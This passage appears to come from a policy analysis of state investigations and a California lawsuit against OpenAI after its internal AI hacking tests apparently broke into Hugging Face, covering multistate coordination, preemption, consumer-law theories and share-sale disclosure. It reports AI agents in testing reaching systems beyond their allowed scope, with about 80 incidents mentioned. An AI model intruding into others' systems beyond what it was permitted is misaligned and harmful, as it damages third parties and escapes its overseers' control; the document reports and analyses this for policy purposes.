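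The states would avoid much duplication if they divided the work along those lines. There is no public evidence that they have, though offices often keep such cooperation confidential. Bonta and Jennings worked together throughout the 2025 review, and both opened inquiries within four months of the hack. But California sued only on behalf of its own people, and neither office has announced a joint investigation. Jennings's subpoena became public two weeks before Bonta sued, which could reflect coordination or just two offices investigating the same event.

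California's lawsuit could help Delaware even without an agreement to cooperate. OpenAI will have to answer the complaint, and Bonta can now ask for documents and question witnesses under a judge's supervision. Jennings will be able to read anything in the public court file. But OpenAI will probably ask the judge to keep technical and security records confidential, and that order could stop Bonta from sharing them.

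### Whether states should police AI testing

The main argument for state action is that nobody else has clear authority to act. No federal law sets safety requirements for companies' internal AI tests. The federal anti-hacking law requires intent, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face. Duball describes President Trump's new safety framework for AI companies as self-regulatory, so it is a poor substitute for a law with penalties.

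State attorneys general had made a broader version of this argument before the hack. In November 2025, Congress was considering a provision in a defense bill that would have overridden state laws on the risks of AI. *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports that 36 attorneys general opposed the provision, arguing that states must be able to use their existing laws and develop new ones. A month later, California Attorney General Bonta and 23 colleagues objected to a suggestion that the Federal Communications Commission could override state AI laws by regulation, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025).

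In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta's office also argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. A lawsuit by Hugging Face, the main victim, could make OpenAI bear more of the cost, but one seems unlikely. Hugging Face's chief executive has said that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Nvidia, which sells chips to OpenAI, bought Hugging Face in September for about $13 billion, according to the CNBC report.

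Opponents of state regulation mainly worry about conflicting rules. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump objected that companies would have to comply with 50 different regulatory regimes. The inquiries into the hack have not created that problem so far, because investigators are asking OpenAI for facts, but conflicts could arise later. The 15 attorneys general wanted OpenAI to stop its hacking tests until it could prove they were safe, whereas a California judge might let the tests continue with better monitoring. OpenAI could satisfy both by following the stricter rule, but then one group of states would in effect decide how the company tests its models everywhere.

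OpenAI already faces overlapping demands from three states and the FTC, and some of the engineers who can answer them are probably also repairing its safeguards. In June, 42 states used a single subpoena, and they could have reduced the duplication by doing the same after the hack. OpenAI has less work to do because it had already assembled many of the relevant records for its own report and for the outside investigators.

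The most serious objection is that states are stretching consumer law to cover an internal test. It applies most strongly to Alabama, which issued its subpoena under a deceptive trade practices law but requested nothing about advertising. The objection is weaker against California, because misleading customers about safety is an ordinary consumer claim and the nuisance claim does not require a customer. Still, a judge applying either law would have to decide how carefully a company must isolate and monitor its agents, with little guidance from lawmakers. Even California's AI safety law offers limited help, because the policy OpenAI adopted under it mostly covers models that the company releases.

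Pusateri said OpenAI wanted "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry". Such standards would be a better long-term solution than lawsuits, because companies would know the rules before they ran a test. But the standards don't exist yet, and they would not reveal what OpenAI's managers knew in June 2026. The states have a good case for investigating what the managers knew now, provided they share the work, but a weaker case for each writing its own testing rules through settlements and court orders.

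### OpenAI's planned share sale

Nothing public shows that the investigations have delayed OpenAI's plan to list its shares on a stock market in 2027 or sooner. But they will affect what the company must tell investors. Federal securities law requires a company selling shares to the public to describe the main risks to its business, its significant lawsuits, and any significant cases it knows a government authority is planning to bring.

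OpenAI would therefore almost certainly have to describe California's lawsuit. It is less clear whether it would have to disclose Delaware's subpoena, which is part of an investigation, though companies often disclose major investigations as a risk. If Jennings told OpenAI that she intended to sue, the company would find it much harder to justify not disclosing the matter.

Investors would probably worry more about a court order than a fine, because an order that slowed the testing or training of new models could reduce OpenAI's revenue for years, while even a large fine would be a single payment. Delaware could also create uncertainty about who controls the company if it challenged the conduct of the Foundation's directors, who appoint OpenAI PBC's board.

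The planned share sale gives both states some leverage, since OpenAI has a reason to settle before it has to describe unresolved cases to investors. Investors who later lost money could also sue OpenAI if it played down the 80 incidents when it sold the shares.
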